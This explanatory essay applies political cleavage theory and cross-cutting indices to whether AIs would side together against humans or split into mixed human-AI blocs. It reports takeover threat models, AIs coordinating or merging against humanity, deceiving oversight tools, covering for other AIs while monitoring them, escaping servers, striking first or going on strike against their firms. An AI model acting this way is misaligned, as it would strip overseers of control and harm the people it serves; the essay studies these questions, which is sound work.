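# Cross-cutting and reinforcing cleavages: would the main line of conflict in a world of many AIs run between AIs and humans?

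## What is a cleavage, and which ones would run through a world of many AIs?

In political sociology, a cleavage is a lasting division between social groups that have different interests, a sense of belonging and some organisation. Class in industrial Europe is the standard case. Workers and employers wanted different things from the law, they knew which group they belonged to, and unions, parties and business associations acted for them. Sociologists use the idea to explain why people in one country fight over religion and people in another over land or language, and why some visible differences never lead to a fight. Related work covers societies with several cleavages at once, where it may matter a great deal whether the same people oppose each other on all of them.

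A world in which many AI systems work, negotiate and compete alongside people would have an obvious division between humans and AIs. It would also be divided by nation, firm and family of AI models, and these divisions would group humans and AIs differently. Sociologists developed cleavage theory for voters, churches and trade unions, so it needs some adapting before it can be applied to such a world.

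### From a difference to a cleavage

Lipset and Rokkan (1967), in *Cleavage Structures, Party Systems, and Voter Alignments*, the essay from which most later work starts, remarked that many relationships in a society can cause controversy, but only a few come to polarise its politics. Left-handed people, for example, have no political party, although they differ from right-handed people in a way that is permanent, easy to see and sometimes inconvenient.

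The usual account of what makes a division a cleavage comes from the political scientists Stefano Bartolini and Peter Mair, who in 1990 named three parts. A cleavage needs a social base, meaning a position in society (such as doing wage work or speaking a minority language) that gives the people who share it common interests. It needs a shared identity, which they described as "a set of values and beliefs which provides a sense of identity". And it needs an organisation, such as a union or a church, that can act for the group. In *Cleavages, social and political*, Bartolini (2011) argues that cleavages last because people's social position, beliefs and behaviour are closely connected.

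Any of the parts can be missing. A statistician can count the people who do routine manual work for low pay, but those people may not think of themselves as a group. Bornschier, Haffert and colleagues, in *Cleavage Formation in the 21st Century*, use Marx's terms to describe this as a "class in itself" that is not yet a "class for itself". Organisation can also be missing, and its importance is easiest to see where it was once dense. For generations, Dutch Catholics and orthodox Protestants each lived inside a network of associations that kept members loyal to their church and shielded them from outside influence. Such church movements, in the Netherlands and elsewhere, had their own trade unions, sports clubs and newspapers.

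Crulli and Emanuele (2025), in *Bringing Rokkan into the twenty-first century*, turned the three parts into a survey test and applied it to eight conflicts in seven Western European countries. A conflict passed on social base if more than half of the people on at least one side rated it as important and the social group expected on that side was over-represented there. It passed on identity if more than half of the people on one side identified with the others on that side. It passed on organisation if people on at least one side named some family of parties as a credible representative more often than they answered that no party was credible. Crulli and Emanuele call a division with a base and an identity but no organisation a "latent cleavage". The conflict between town and country is an example. Of those who took the rural side, 54% thought the conflict was important and 69% identified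 with their group, but their most common answer about parties was that none was credible.

Only one side has to meet their test for a conflict to count as a cleavage. A small linguistic minority can organise and keep a conflict alive for decades while the majority hardly thinks about it. In all eight cases in their data, the side that wanted to change the existing order was the only one on which most people found the conflict important. On this reading, a cleavage between humans and AIs would not require both sides to have organised.

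Bartolini added that a cleavage is more likely when a group is harder to leave. Kriesi (2010), in *Restructuration of Partisan Politics and the Emergence of a New Cleavage*, reports this point with the example of a young man who fails to get a job because his surname is Iovanovic. He cannot change how employers read the name on his own, so he may look for a remedy that helps everyone in his group, or he may give up. Where people can leave a group easily, they tend to solve their problems by leaving, which makes the group hard to mobilise.

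Not everyone accepts that a cleavage needs all three parts. Hooghe and Marks (2024), in *How Does the Education Cleavage Stack Up Against the Classic Cleavages*, point out that the socialist and Christian parties of the past could recruit from existing unions and congregations, whereas the newer green and nationalist parties of Western Europe could not. Yet the green parties still draw heavily on people with higher education, and the nationalist parties on people without it. Hooghe and Marks therefore treat the durable link between a social group and its political behaviour as the core of a cleavage, and they look for that link in over-representation. For example, if industrial workers are half of all voters but 80% of one party's voters, class structures that party's support. The choice of definition matters for AI because AI systems have no old unions or congregations, so requiring such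 organizations would rule out a human–AI cleavage in advance. It seems better to use the three parts as a checklist and to observe who sides with whom.

### Two towns

Easton and Weston are two imaginary towns with 1,000 adults each. In both, half the adults are Catholic and half are Protestant, and half rent their land and half own it. In Easton, all 500 Catholics rent and all 500 Protestants own. In Weston, 250 of the Catholics rent and 250 own, and the same is true of the Protestants.

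The two divisions in Easton are reinforcing, which means that they split the town into the same two groups. When the town argues about rents one year and about religious teaching in the school the next, the same 500 people are on each side. The divisions in Weston are cross-cutting. A Catholic tenant there sides with Protestant tenants on rents and with Catholic landowners on religious teaching. The sociologist Lewis Coser, among others, thought this reshuffling would dampen conflict.

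The towns are based on two invented societies in Selway's *The Measurement of Cross-cutting Cleavages and Other Multidimensional Cleavage Structures* (2011). Selway counts two divisions as perfectly cross-cutting when knowing a person's side on one doesn't help you guess her side on the other. The groups need not be equal in size. If only a fifth of Weston were Catholic, religion and land would still cross-cut, provided that a fifth of the tenants and a fifth of the landowners were Catholic. Real places mostly lie between the two towns. Suppose 400 of Easton's 500 Catholics and 100 of its Protestants were tenants. Religion would then be a good but imperfect guide to who rents. Selway has an index that measures such degrees of cross-cutting.

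He also warns that the number of groups in a society is a poor guide to its conflicts unless one also knows how the groups overlap. Weston contains four combinations of religion and landholding, and Easton only two. On a common measure of diversity, the chance that two people picked at random belong to different combinations, Weston scores 0.75 and Easton 0.5. Weston therefore appears more divided, although most people would expect the conflict to be in Easton. Likewise, a world with fifty AI developers would not necessarily have cross-cutting ties.

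Now suppose that Weston's Protestants are split between Methodists and Baptists. This division is nested, meaning that it lies wholly inside one group of another division. Every Baptist is a Protestant, and Catholics are on neither side. Nested and cross-cutting divisions both make it harder for the Protestants to act as one body. But landholding, which is cross-cutting, also gives some Catholics and some Protestants a position in common, while the split between Methodists and Baptists gives Catholics at most a chance to bargain with one group against the other.

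### Four lines in a world of many AIs

Four divisions could plausibly separate allies from opponents in such a world. One divides all humans from all AI systems. The others are nation and firm, which are familiar, and model lineage, which is new.

A lineage is a family of AI models descended from the same base model or training programme. A base model is a large general-purpose model trained on a vast body of text and other data. Developers usually start with one and then train it further to follow instructions, write software or decline certain requests, so one base model can have many descendants. Anthropic's Claude models form one lineage and OpenAI's GPT models another. Members of a lineage share much of their training, and so perhaps some of their habits. Copies of a single model are closer still, since a developer can run thousands of them at once with identical parameters (the numbers,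 fixed in training, that determine how a model behaves). Descent can be unclear when developers train new models partly on the output of other firms' models, and whether to call the result one family or two is then a matter of taste.

People belong to a nation by citizenship and to a firm by a contract they can end, but an AI system has neither. Someone who calls a system "American" or "the bank's" may be referring to its ownership (who holds the legal rights to the model and controls the machines it runs on), its deployment (whom a particular copy is working for today) or its training (who shaped its behaviour, with what data and for what purposes). These often connect a system to different parties. For example, a hospital in Lyon might rent a model from a Californian developer and use it through a data centre in Ireland. The system would be American by ownership and training, but the copy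 on the ward would work for a French employer under French law. If the hospital and the developer fell out, it isn't obvious which of them the copy would "belong" to, and still less obvious what it would do.

Divisions between nations and between firms put humans and AIs together on both sides, since a company and its competitor each have human staff and AI systems. A developer bloc here means a firm or state acting as one side together with the humans and AI systems that work for it. Lineage is different, because humans have none. It divides the AIs among themselves, as Methodists and Baptists are divided within Protestantism, and rivalry between lineages could split the AIs without giving any human a tie to any of them. In practice, lineage often overlaps with firm. If a developer keeps its models to itself, the AIs it runs in its own offices all share its lineage, and the two divisions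 reinforce each other. If it publishes a model's parameters, firms in rival countries can build models descended from the same one, and lineage begins to cut across firm and nation.

On the checklist, the human–AI line has a clear base in law. Humans own property, sign contracts and vote, while AI systems are property that an owner may copy, retrain or switch off. Whether AI systems have interests in the sense that tenants do is disputed, but if they have any, this difference would give them some that differ from ours. Exit is also about as hard as it could be. A tenant can buy land and a Catholic can convert, but a human can't become an AI system, or an AI system a human.

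The second part, a shared identity, is uncertain. Everyone understands the phrase "we humans", but it has rarely affected how people vote. AI systems readily describe themselves as AIs, but that by itself does not show a sense of belonging that would affect their choice of allies. We can settle the matter only by observing what they do. No lasting body enrols humans as humans for a contest with AIs, and no known lasting body enrols AIs as AIs across the firms that own them. The human–AI line therefore has the first part of a cleavage but lacks the third, organisation. It would count as a latent cleavage in Crulli and Emanuele's sense if a shared identity turned out to be present on even one side. National divisions among humans have all three parts, and states do the organising. Firms have interests and plenty of organisation but usually a weaker identity, a combination that Bartolini, in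 Kriesi's account, calls a "corporate divide".

### Conflict with AIs and conflict about AI

There are people on both sides when illustrators sue a developer over the use of their pictures, residents try to stop a data centre, or two parties quarrel over how strictly to regulate AI. These are conflicts about AI. In a conflict between humans and AIs, AI systems would be one of the sides. They would pursue an outcome that humans resisted, and would keep pursuing it against the wishes of the people in charge of them. People easily confuse the two kinds of conflict in public debate because the word "AI" comes up in both.

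Earlier technologies produced conflicts of the first kind. The Industrial Revolution set workers against owners, and machines were on neither side. Hooghe and Marks trace the present divide between voters with and without higher education to an information revolution that began in the 1960s and changed whose skills were valuable, and nobody describes that divide as one between people and computers. AI could well repeat the pattern on a larger scale, with humans as both the winners and the losers. Kriesi also considers whether shared values, rather than a shared place in the economy, can hold each side of a cleavage together. People who want to slow AI down and people who want to speed it up might become two such groups. That would be a deep cleavage about AI, but it would divide humans from one another rather than from AIs.

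Unlike looms, AI systems can act in a dispute. This may be new, and it creates awkward intermediate cases. If two states fight and each uses its own AI systems against the other, AIs take part in the fighting, but the line of conflict runs between two developer blocs. If some humans side with AI systems that are resisting their owners, one camp is mixed and the other may be wholly human. Whatever the dispute is about, it helps to ask who sides with whom, and whether the AIs would still take part if their owners told them to stop.

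Salience here means how far people or agents use a division to choose allies and opponents. A world of many AIs will have many divisions, and most of them, like handedness, may never lead anyone to take sides. The main question is whether the most salient division in struggles over power would be between humans and AIs, with humans together on one side and AIs of every firm, nation and lineage on the other, or whether the main conflicts would set mixed blocs of humans and AIs against each other.

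## Who expects AIs to side together against humans, and who expects mixed blocs?

Most of the argument over this question is in essays and comment threads by people who study AI risk, and much of it predates AI systems that could plausibly take sides. Few of the writers use the word "cleavage", but their disagreement about whether AIs would side together against humans is about which division would be most salient. Their reasons mostly concern the parts of a cleavage: common interests, a shared identity and the ability to act together.

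### Why AIs might form one side

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AI systems could defeat all of humanity even if none was cleverer than a skilled human. His argument rests mainly on how many of them there could be. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer that had just trained the first human-level system could use the same machines to run several hundred million copies for about a year. The copies could earn money, buy more hardware and multiply until they rivalled humanity in numbers and resources.

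One objection is that the AIs of many firms and governments would keep each other in check. Karnofsky replied that such a balance of power would not help if the AIs had different goals from humans and were willing to coordinate, because only the total strength of each side would then matter. But he assumed that they would coordinate, as *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* objects. When a reader asked why AIs should side with each other, Karnofsky said that there was no clear answer. He thought it reasonably likely that AIs all built by very similar processes would share many goals and find it easier to coordinate with each other than with humans.

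Similar AIs may be able to communicate easily, but they don't necessarily have common interests. Two trading systems built the same way may each have the goal of growing their own owner's account, and this similarity makes them competitors. Karnofsky's argument works best if training gives AIs goals that don't refer to an owner, such as acquiring computing power for a shared purpose.

The number of distinct AIs also matters. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that if one to five companies each ran one to three of their smartest models in a million copies, about ten "minds" would decide almost everything. Ten parties can reach an agreement more easily than ten million, but they could also be rivals. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo considers it more likely than not that humans will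 lose control of AI under present race conditions. But they could lose control to a single firm's AIs acting alone, so his forecast doesn't settle whom the other AIs would side with.

AIs might also cooperate without wanting the same things. The computer engineer Wei Dai, in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), suggests that they could merge. Two systems that each have a utility function (a rule that scores every outcome by how much the system wants it) could build a single successor that pursues a weighted sum of the two functions, and hand everything over to it. Neither would then have to trust the other to keep a promise later, and humans have no comparable method.

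Dai uses this to argue against the economist Robin Hanson, who had suggested that AIs might respect human property because they would rely on the same laws to keep the peace among themselves. AIs that could merge wouldn't need those laws. Dai also notes that a system that lets humans shut it down or change it probably couldn't merge with one that doesn't. He worries that controllable systems would therefore lose out to systems that combine freely. If he is right, human control, where it works, would also keep some AIs out of any such coalition. Merging is still a conjecture, though. Today's systems are neural networks, and nobody knows how to find a separate utility function inside one, if there is one.

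Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, makes a stronger claim, which Kokotajlo quotes in the forum thread *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait On AI Risk*. If there were twenty superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any human) with different goals, plus humanity, Yudkowsky thinks the obvious outcome is that the twenty would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. He argues that humans can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, so they couldn't join agreements that depend on doing so. Hanson finds it quite implausible that all such AIs would naturally combine.

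### The colonial analogy

Kokotajlo agrees with Yudkowsky. In a comment on Dai's post, which he repeats in the thread about Hanson, he points out that the European powers fought each other constantly yet divided up much of Africa, Asia and South America more or less peacefully. A Native American who expected the European balance of power to protect his people would have been badly mistaken. Kokotajlo expects something similar from AIs. They may have different designs, owners and objectives, and may even be fighting each other, yet still cut humans out of whatever deal they reach, as European powers often did with their native allies.

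Kokotajlo expects a period in which every AI faction has human followers, many of them won over by lies, and a later one in which the AIs get rid of them. If several such factions competed for power, they could all turn on one AI and defeat it, but they would then have to choose whether to turn on another AI or on the humans. Since AIs would be gaining power relative to humans, the humans would sooner or later be more of a burden to their allies than a help.

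His opponent in the thread, apparently Hanson himself, can believe that AIs would become powerful but doubts that they would naturally form a coalition against us. Kokotajlo had compared AIs to humans, who ganged up on horses. The opponent answers that horses are terrible at coordinating, and that they didn't build humans and bring them into a horse society where each human served a particular horse.

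Kokotajlo replies with a story about an imaginary island, Atlantis, which European explorers reach in 1500. High cliffs protect it from invasion, and its religion forbids the inhabitants to learn how European technology works, which stands for humans being unable to keep up with AI research. Atlanteans buy European slaves and hire European craftsmen and managers. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber them a hundred to one and run almost the whole economy. Kokotajlo thinks the Atlanteans of 1500 should fear for their future, even though every European arrives as a servant or an employee.

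The story makes it hard to believe that starting out as servants would keep AIs subordinate. It is less helpful for predicting who would side with whom. The Europeans in it share an origin and have skills that no Atlantean may acquire, so they look like one group from the start. Readers may therefore not ask whether the French workers of one Atlantean house would fight the Spanish workers of another.

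Real conquests were messier. Kokotajlo (2020) looked at three of them in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, warning that he is not a historian and that such cases prove nothing about AI. In Peru, he recounts, the Spanish ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca, who escaped and rebelled. Manco wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital. The Spanish then fought each other for a while, but still completed their domination of the region by 1572.

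That fits the analogy well. But Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reports the historian Matthew Restall's finding that many of the conquistadors were Indigenous and a significant number were Black Africans, so the armies were mixed blocs. If Europeans later took most of the gains, the division between Europeans and natives mattered more in dividing the spoils than in the fighting. Kokotajlo's argument allows for this, since he expects each AI faction to have human allies for a time. So someone could expect mixed blocs to fight each other and still expect the humans on every side to end up losing.

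### Hanson's complaint, and Barnett's addition

Hanson accuses people who fear AIs as a group of "othering" them. *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* (Carlsmith, 2024) reconstructs his argument. People fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill us, seize property and overthrow governments, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson disputes both expectations. He thinks developers will shape AIs to fill roles made for humans, and that law and social pressure will restrain AIs as they do humans. He also thinks the values of future humans will drift far from ours even without AI. If he is right, the extra fear of AIs is just partiality towards our own group.

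The philosopher Carlsmith answers Hanson that some differences do warrant fear, and that tolerance doesn't require trusting a murderer with power. He thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs that fit into the human economy will have humanlike values. He also thinks Hanson assumes too much about the law, which may no longer protect humans once AIs hold most of the hard power. If the values of future humans would horrify us even on reflection, Carlsmith sees that as a reason to steer the future more, though he admits that this conclusion makes him uncomfortable.

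However, even if I were right to fear each of a thousand AIs, they might not act together. Matthew Barnett, in a comment on Carlsmith's essay, thinks Carlsmith left out this part of Hanson's complaint. On Barnett's reading, Hanson also rejects the assumption that AIs are all alike and would unite against us. Barnett compares AIs to smart people, who could perhaps defeat everyone else if they joined forces but don't try, because they have different interests and hardly think of themselves as a group. He expects future conflicts over power to divide along lines other than AIs against humans.

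Barnett concludes from this that we shouldn't treat many AIs as a single agent, even if they are copies of the same model. He also expects that AIs, like humans, would find a violent takeover hard to organise, because every agent they let into the plan might expose it. And he sees no special reason for an AI trained to catch deception by other AIs to switch sides, because it needn't think of itself as "an AI" in a struggle with "the humans".

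Barnett's comparison of AIs to smart people has a weakness, because AI systems are all property, whichever firm runs them, and could share a grievance that smart people lack. He is still right that a shared position doesn't produce a shared identity by itself, but AIs seem to have a clearer basis for one than smart people do.

Another commenter, Nick K., replied that Barnett was assuming a world with many robustly aligned AIs, meaning AIs that reliably want what humans intended them to want. Without that assumption, Nick K. thought, AIs might not unite, but the result would probably look the same to us. This seems right about the danger, since AIs could harm humans while competing with each other, just as rival fishing boats can empty a lake. But whether the AIs had joined forces would still matter in practice, because humans can bargain with one of several rivals or play them off against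 each other.

If AIs don't unite, humans will probably be on more than one side too. For a conflict to run between humans and AIs, every human would have to refuse to ally with any AI, which is unlikely because humans have quarrels of their own. A state in trouble might welcome an AI that had escaped from a hostile country's servers, and the resulting alliances wouldn't necessarily follow today's borders. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* objects that Karnofsky's picture omits the fierce competition between states over territory, raw materials and computing power. Some of those states might see a world with one dominant AI power as a threat to their existence.

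### Trust between AIs with different owners

The easy cooperation that Dai describes requires AIs to look inside each other, or to have some equally good reason for trust. It isn't clear why their owners would allow such inspection. A bank has good reason to inspect its own AI, using tools that read the network's internal workings and other AIs that monitor its behavior, and equally good reason to stop competitors from inspecting it. AIs would then be more transparent to their own firm than to AIs elsewhere, which would make a union of all AI workers hard to form.

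Methods that help AIs trust each other may also help humans watch them. If AIs conspired by email, a human could pose as an AI and ask about the plan. If an AI could prove to another AI that it will keep its word, it could perhaps prove the same thing to its owner. A conspirator could also inform on the rest, and humans could reward it through the courts and contracts that the others plan to overthrow. Even if the AIs won, they might not keep their promises to each other. A program that can copy itself to other machines may be harder to punish for breaking a promise than a human, who has one body and finds it hard to hide.

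All of this assumes that oversight works. Karnofsky did not take for granted that techniques for reading and checking AIs would succeed. An AI much more capable than its owner's tools might deceive them, and if two AIs accused each other of plotting, humans might be unable to tell which one was lying. Humans might also offer an AI too little to inform on others. The argument from ownership is therefore fairly strong for AIs of roughly human ability and becomes weaker as AIs surpass humans.

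### Would war follow the human–AI line?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, starts from AIs with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours, and asks whether the conflict would become violent. He uses the bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. In the model, the thing in dispute is worth 1, war destroys a share d of it, and side A wins with probability p. War is then worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. These add up to only 1 − d, so some peaceful division always leaves both sides better off than war. If the odds are even and war destroys a fifth of what is in dispute, each side expects 0.4 from war, and both would prefer any split that gives A more than 0.4 and less than 0.6.

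War breaks out in this model when the sides disagree about the odds, or when one can't trust the other to keep a bargain. Goldstein thinks shifts in power would make bargains between humans and AIs especially hard to trust. Suppose humans would win a war with probability 0.8 today but only 0.3 in ten years, and war at either time would destroy a fifth of the prize. War today is worth 0.64 of the prize to humans. In ten years the AIs could expect 0.56 from war and would accept no less, which leaves humans with 0.44 at most. The AIs can promise today to leave humans more, but they will have no reason to keep the promise. If most of what matters lies in the later years, humans do better to fight now, and AIs that foresee this may strike first.

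This calculation applies whether or not one side is human. Goldstein's example is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to prevent a shift in power between two states. If one developer bloc's AIs began to improve themselves much faster than another's, the slower bloc would have the same motive to attack, and its humans and AIs would share it. Progress in AI as a whole would create this motive between humans and AIs only if AIs from different blocs were going to pool their strength, which is what is in dispute.

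Goldstein's argument about focal points does apply specifically to conflict between humans and AIs. A focal point is a conspicuous limit that each side expects the other to respect, such as a river or the rule against using gas. In his example, two sides get payoffs of 0.4 each if both limit a war and 0.1 each if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side therefore does better by holding back if it expects the other to, and focal points make this expectation reasonable. They usually need some symmetry between the sides. States spare each other's cities partly because both have cities to lose, but AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory of their own, and their data centres may be in the middle of our cities.

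Two mixed blocs would both have people and cities, so most of the familiar limits on war could survive between them. Goldstein's argument is therefore a good reason to think that a war between humans and AIs would be unusually destructive. It does little to show that such a war is likely, because he uses missing focal points to explain how a war escalates rather than why it starts.

He suggests that AIs and humans may analyse evidence so differently that they disagree about who would win a war. Two AIs with similar training might agree more readily, and so settle disputes that either would end up fighting humans over. But firms and states also hide their AIs' abilities from rivals, which could cause wars between blocs.

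Under Goldstein's forum post of the same title, a reader complained that Goldstein imagines one united human party and one united AI party. Goldstein answered that he had discussed the unity of AIs without resolving it, and that his key assumption was that one AI, or several acting together, would gather enough power to compete with human states. In the paper, he suggests AIs might do this by first going on strike at the companies they work for, then pooling money for projects that benefit AIs, and later developing voting, police and taxes. He thinks that even without their own government, AIs might fight civil wars in which AIs and humans resemble two ethnic groups in one country.

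He also suggests ways to prevent AIs from uniting. Developers could build them on a wide range of designs to make coordination harder, and states could give each system a strong national identity and perhaps some legal rights. These measures would be pointless if a common AI side were inevitable. Goldstein is therefore best understood as claiming only that peace would be hard to keep if AIs did become one of the sides.

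### What the disagreement implies about cleavages

Karnofsky's view implies that similar training gives AIs from every firm enough in common to make the division between humans and AIs more salient than divisions by firm or lineage. An AI should then be readier to cooperate with an unfamiliar AI from another lineage than with the humans it works for. If AIs favoured only their own lineage, that would be evidence of a nested division among them rather than a single AI side. Barnett's view implies that AIs lack the shared identity that a cleavage requires. It would be evidence against this view if AIs that firms had trained to monitor other AIs regularly covered for systems built by other firms. The argument from ownership implies that cooperation among AIs will mostly stay within firms.

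Kokotajlo's view is harder to test because it implies that conflict may run between firms or nations for as long as human allies are useful, and then between humans and AIs when the winners divide the gains. Loyalty from AIs in 2026 would be weak evidence about that later stage. Better evidence would be how AIs treat human partners they no longer need, or whether winning coalitions in general tend to drop their weakest members.

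Hanson thinks humans are currently the ones drawing the line between themselves and AIs, and one side drawing it may be enough to create a cleavage. Goldstein thinks humans are very likely to see AIs as an out-group, and that political leaders may be tempted to scapegoat AIs when people lose their jobs. If humans began to treat all AIs as one enemy, AIs that previously had little to do with each other would have a reason to cooperate.

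## When would the human–AI line coincide with firm, nation and lineage?

If every hospital staffed its wards with both nurses and AIs, a dispute between two hospitals would put humans and AIs on both sides. If one hospital employed only people and the other ran almost entirely on AIs, the same dispute would set humans against AIs, even though it began over something else. Political scientists have ways of measuring where a society lies between these extremes, and a few invented populations show how the measures would work for humans and AIs.

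### Two measures

Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor proposed the older measure in 1970. It is the share of all pairs of members who are on the same side of exactly one of two divisions. *Crosscutting Cleavages and Political Conflict* (Gordon, Landa and Le Bihan, 2015) illustrates it with three equal factions. A and B disagree on both of two questions, while C agrees with A on one and with B on the other. Two of the three pairs of factions agree on exactly one question, so the measure is 2/3. If C agreed with B on both, it would be 0.

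In a large population the share is close to

Σp(x)² + Σp(y)² − 2Σp(xy)²

where p(x) is the fraction of members in each group of one division, p(y) the fraction in each group of the other, and p(xy) the fraction in each combination of the two. For Weston, the town where religion and landholding cross-cut, this gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 2(0.25) = 0.5. For Easton, where all the Catholics rent and all the Protestants own, it gives 0.

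Selway built his 2011 index on a standard test of statistical independence. The test uses a table with the groups of one division as rows and the groups of the other as columns. O is the number of members in a cell, and E is the number one would expect there if the divisions were unrelated (the row total times the column total, divided by the number of members n). Then

χ² = Σ(O − E)² / E

V = √(χ² / (n × m))

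index = 1 − V

where m is one less than the number of groups on whichever division has fewer of them. V is known as Cramér's V. It is 0 when the divisions are independent, and with two groups on one of the divisions it reaches 1 when a member's group on the other division settles which of the two she is in.

Selway calculated the index for language and religion in over a hundred countries. Switzerland scores 0.70. Its German and French speakers both include many Protestants and many Catholics, but its Italian speakers are nearly all Catholic. Israel has the lowest score, 0.05, because its Arabic speakers are overwhelmingly Muslim and its Hebrew speakers are almost all Jewish.

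### Three invented populations

Each of the following populations has 100 humans and 100 AIs. They are illustrations, and none of the numbers is an estimate of anything.

Put 50 of the humans and 50 of the AIs in each of two firms. Every cell of the table has exactly the 50 members that independence predicts, so V is 0 and Selway's index is 1. For Rae and Taylor's measure, there are 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs. In 5,000 of them, two humans or two AIs work for different firms, and in another 5,000 a human and an AI work for the same firm. The measure is 10,000 / 19,900, or about 0.50. (Selway prints the formula with N(N − 1) underneath, which counts each pair twice, so the pairs on top must count twice as well.)

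We can also divide the same 200 members by whether they own property, ignoring their firms. Ninety humans do, ten don't, and no AI does, because the law treats AIs as property. If ownership were unrelated to being human, each side would have 45 owners. χ² comes to about 163.6 and V to 0.90, which leaves an index of 0.10, not far above Israel's.

In the third population, the AIs belong to two lineages, one of 60 and one of 40. Humans have no lineage, so they form their own category. V is 1 and the index is 0, as in Easton.

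| Division compared with the human–AI line | V | Selway's index | Rae and Taylor's share | Human–AI pairs on the same side of it (of 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two mixed firms | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 5,000 |
| Owning property | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1,000 |
| Lineage | 1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |

Lineage scores 0, even though it divides the AIs, because anyone who knows a member's lineage also knows whether that member is human. Rae and Taylor's share is a little above 0 because it includes the 2,400 pairs of AIs from different lineages. Selway adds to their definition the condition that groups separating two members of one side must also contain members of the other side. These lineages contain no humans, so they fail his condition, but Rae and Taylor's formula counts the pairs anyway.

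The last column matters most here. Suppose the 60 AIs and the 40 AIs disagree over who gets to use a data centre. Each lineage may seek human help, and humans may benefit as the two bid for it. But no human starts out on either side, and the winning lineage gains no new tie to humans. A human and an AI can share a position only through something both can belong to, such as a firm, a nation, a common owner or a shared piece of work.

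Neither measure shows how many human–AI pairs share a firm or a property position. If the two mixed firms broke up into ten, each with 10 humans and 10 AIs, Selway's index would still be 1 and Rae and Taylor's share would still be 0.50, but the number of human–AI pairs who share a firm would fall from 5,000 to 1,000. The number for property is also 1,000, but those pairs involve only ten of the humans, who are in the same position as all hundred AIs. With ten firms, every human would have ten AI colleagues.

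### How firms and nations could come to coincide with it

Firms could move away from the mixed case without anyone intending it. Suppose one of the two firms automates until it has 90 AIs and 10 humans, while its competitor has 90 humans and 10 AIs. V is now 0.8 and the index is 0.2. An ordinary commercial conflict between the firms would set mostly AIs against mostly humans.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a legal form, the "A-corp", that could push firms further in this direction. Humans would own an A-corp, but AIs would run it, and it could hold property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. It might have no human staff. Its human owners would still link it to people, but a passive shareholder would have less to do with its AIs than a human colleague would. A-corps might also divide AIs from one another. Arbel and colleagues expect the AIs in charge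 of an A-corp to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, because a mistake could lose them the money and computing power they need.

National divisions would be slower to coincide with the human–AI line, since most countries will have many humans and many AIs. The closest case would be a war between a state that had banned AIs and a state that relied on them. Even then, the second state would presumably have human citizens with a lot to lose.

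### One lineage in two rival states

Humans and AIs can't share a lineage, but lineage can change how strongly a shared nation or firm ties them together. Suppose two hostile states each have 50 humans and 50 AIs. Nation cross-cuts the human–AI line, just as firm did with the two mixed firms. If each state trains its own models and keeps them secret, lineage follows the border, so each AI shares a lineage with the other AIs in its state but not with those across the border.

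If both states run descendants of the same published model, every AI is related to all 50 AIs in the enemy state. By contrast, only some humans have foreign cousins or trading partners. Selway's index for nation and the human–AI line is 1 whether or not the states share a lineage, so it does not capture the effect of these ties between AIs.

Kinship doesn't necessarily create loyalty. The German emperor and the British king were first cousins, yet their countries went to war in 1914. Two copies of a model may be no friendlier if rival armies have retrained them to defeat each other. But if AIs did prefer their own lineage, those in rival national blocs would be more inclined to side with each other if they shared a lineage, and with their own bloc if each bloc had a separate one.

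Some model lineages are already used on both sides of a political rivalry. These are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and many of the most popular are Chinese. A report by two US House committees found that China's military uses DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen in cyber training exercises, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). Procurement records in the report show the military looking for servers to run such models for a command system. A year earlier, a Reuters analysis of research papers, patents and tenders had linked the same two lineages to work on drone swarms and robotic dogs, as The Decoder reported in *Deepseek emerges as key AI partner in China's military research*.

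In June 2026, Lindy, a 25-person AI start-up in San Francisco, replaced Anthropic's Claude with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 as its default. Lindy says the switch cut the cost of running its models by about 95%. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made two other Chinese models the default for its engineers. Both cases come from 凤凰网's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026), a Chinese news article about American spending on open models.

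Some governments have funded models built on Chinese ones. Japan's national AI programme part-funded Rakuten AI 3.0, which turned out to be based on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. A model from the lab Abeja, which also received Japanese state funding, is based on Qwen, as is Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion.

This falls short of two armies running the same lineage against each other, because Lindy and Coinbase are not part of the American state and a model for Japanese shoppers is not a weapon. But there are many related models. *The ATOM Report* (2026) dates Chinese open models overtaking American ones in total downloads to the summer of 2025. That September, 63% of new fine-tuned models (existing models trained further for a particular use) on the public library Hugging Face were built on Chinese models,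 according to a Stanford analysis covered in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. By August 2026 the library held 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, in a Hugging Face count quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, claims more than 300,000, Fortune (2026) reports.

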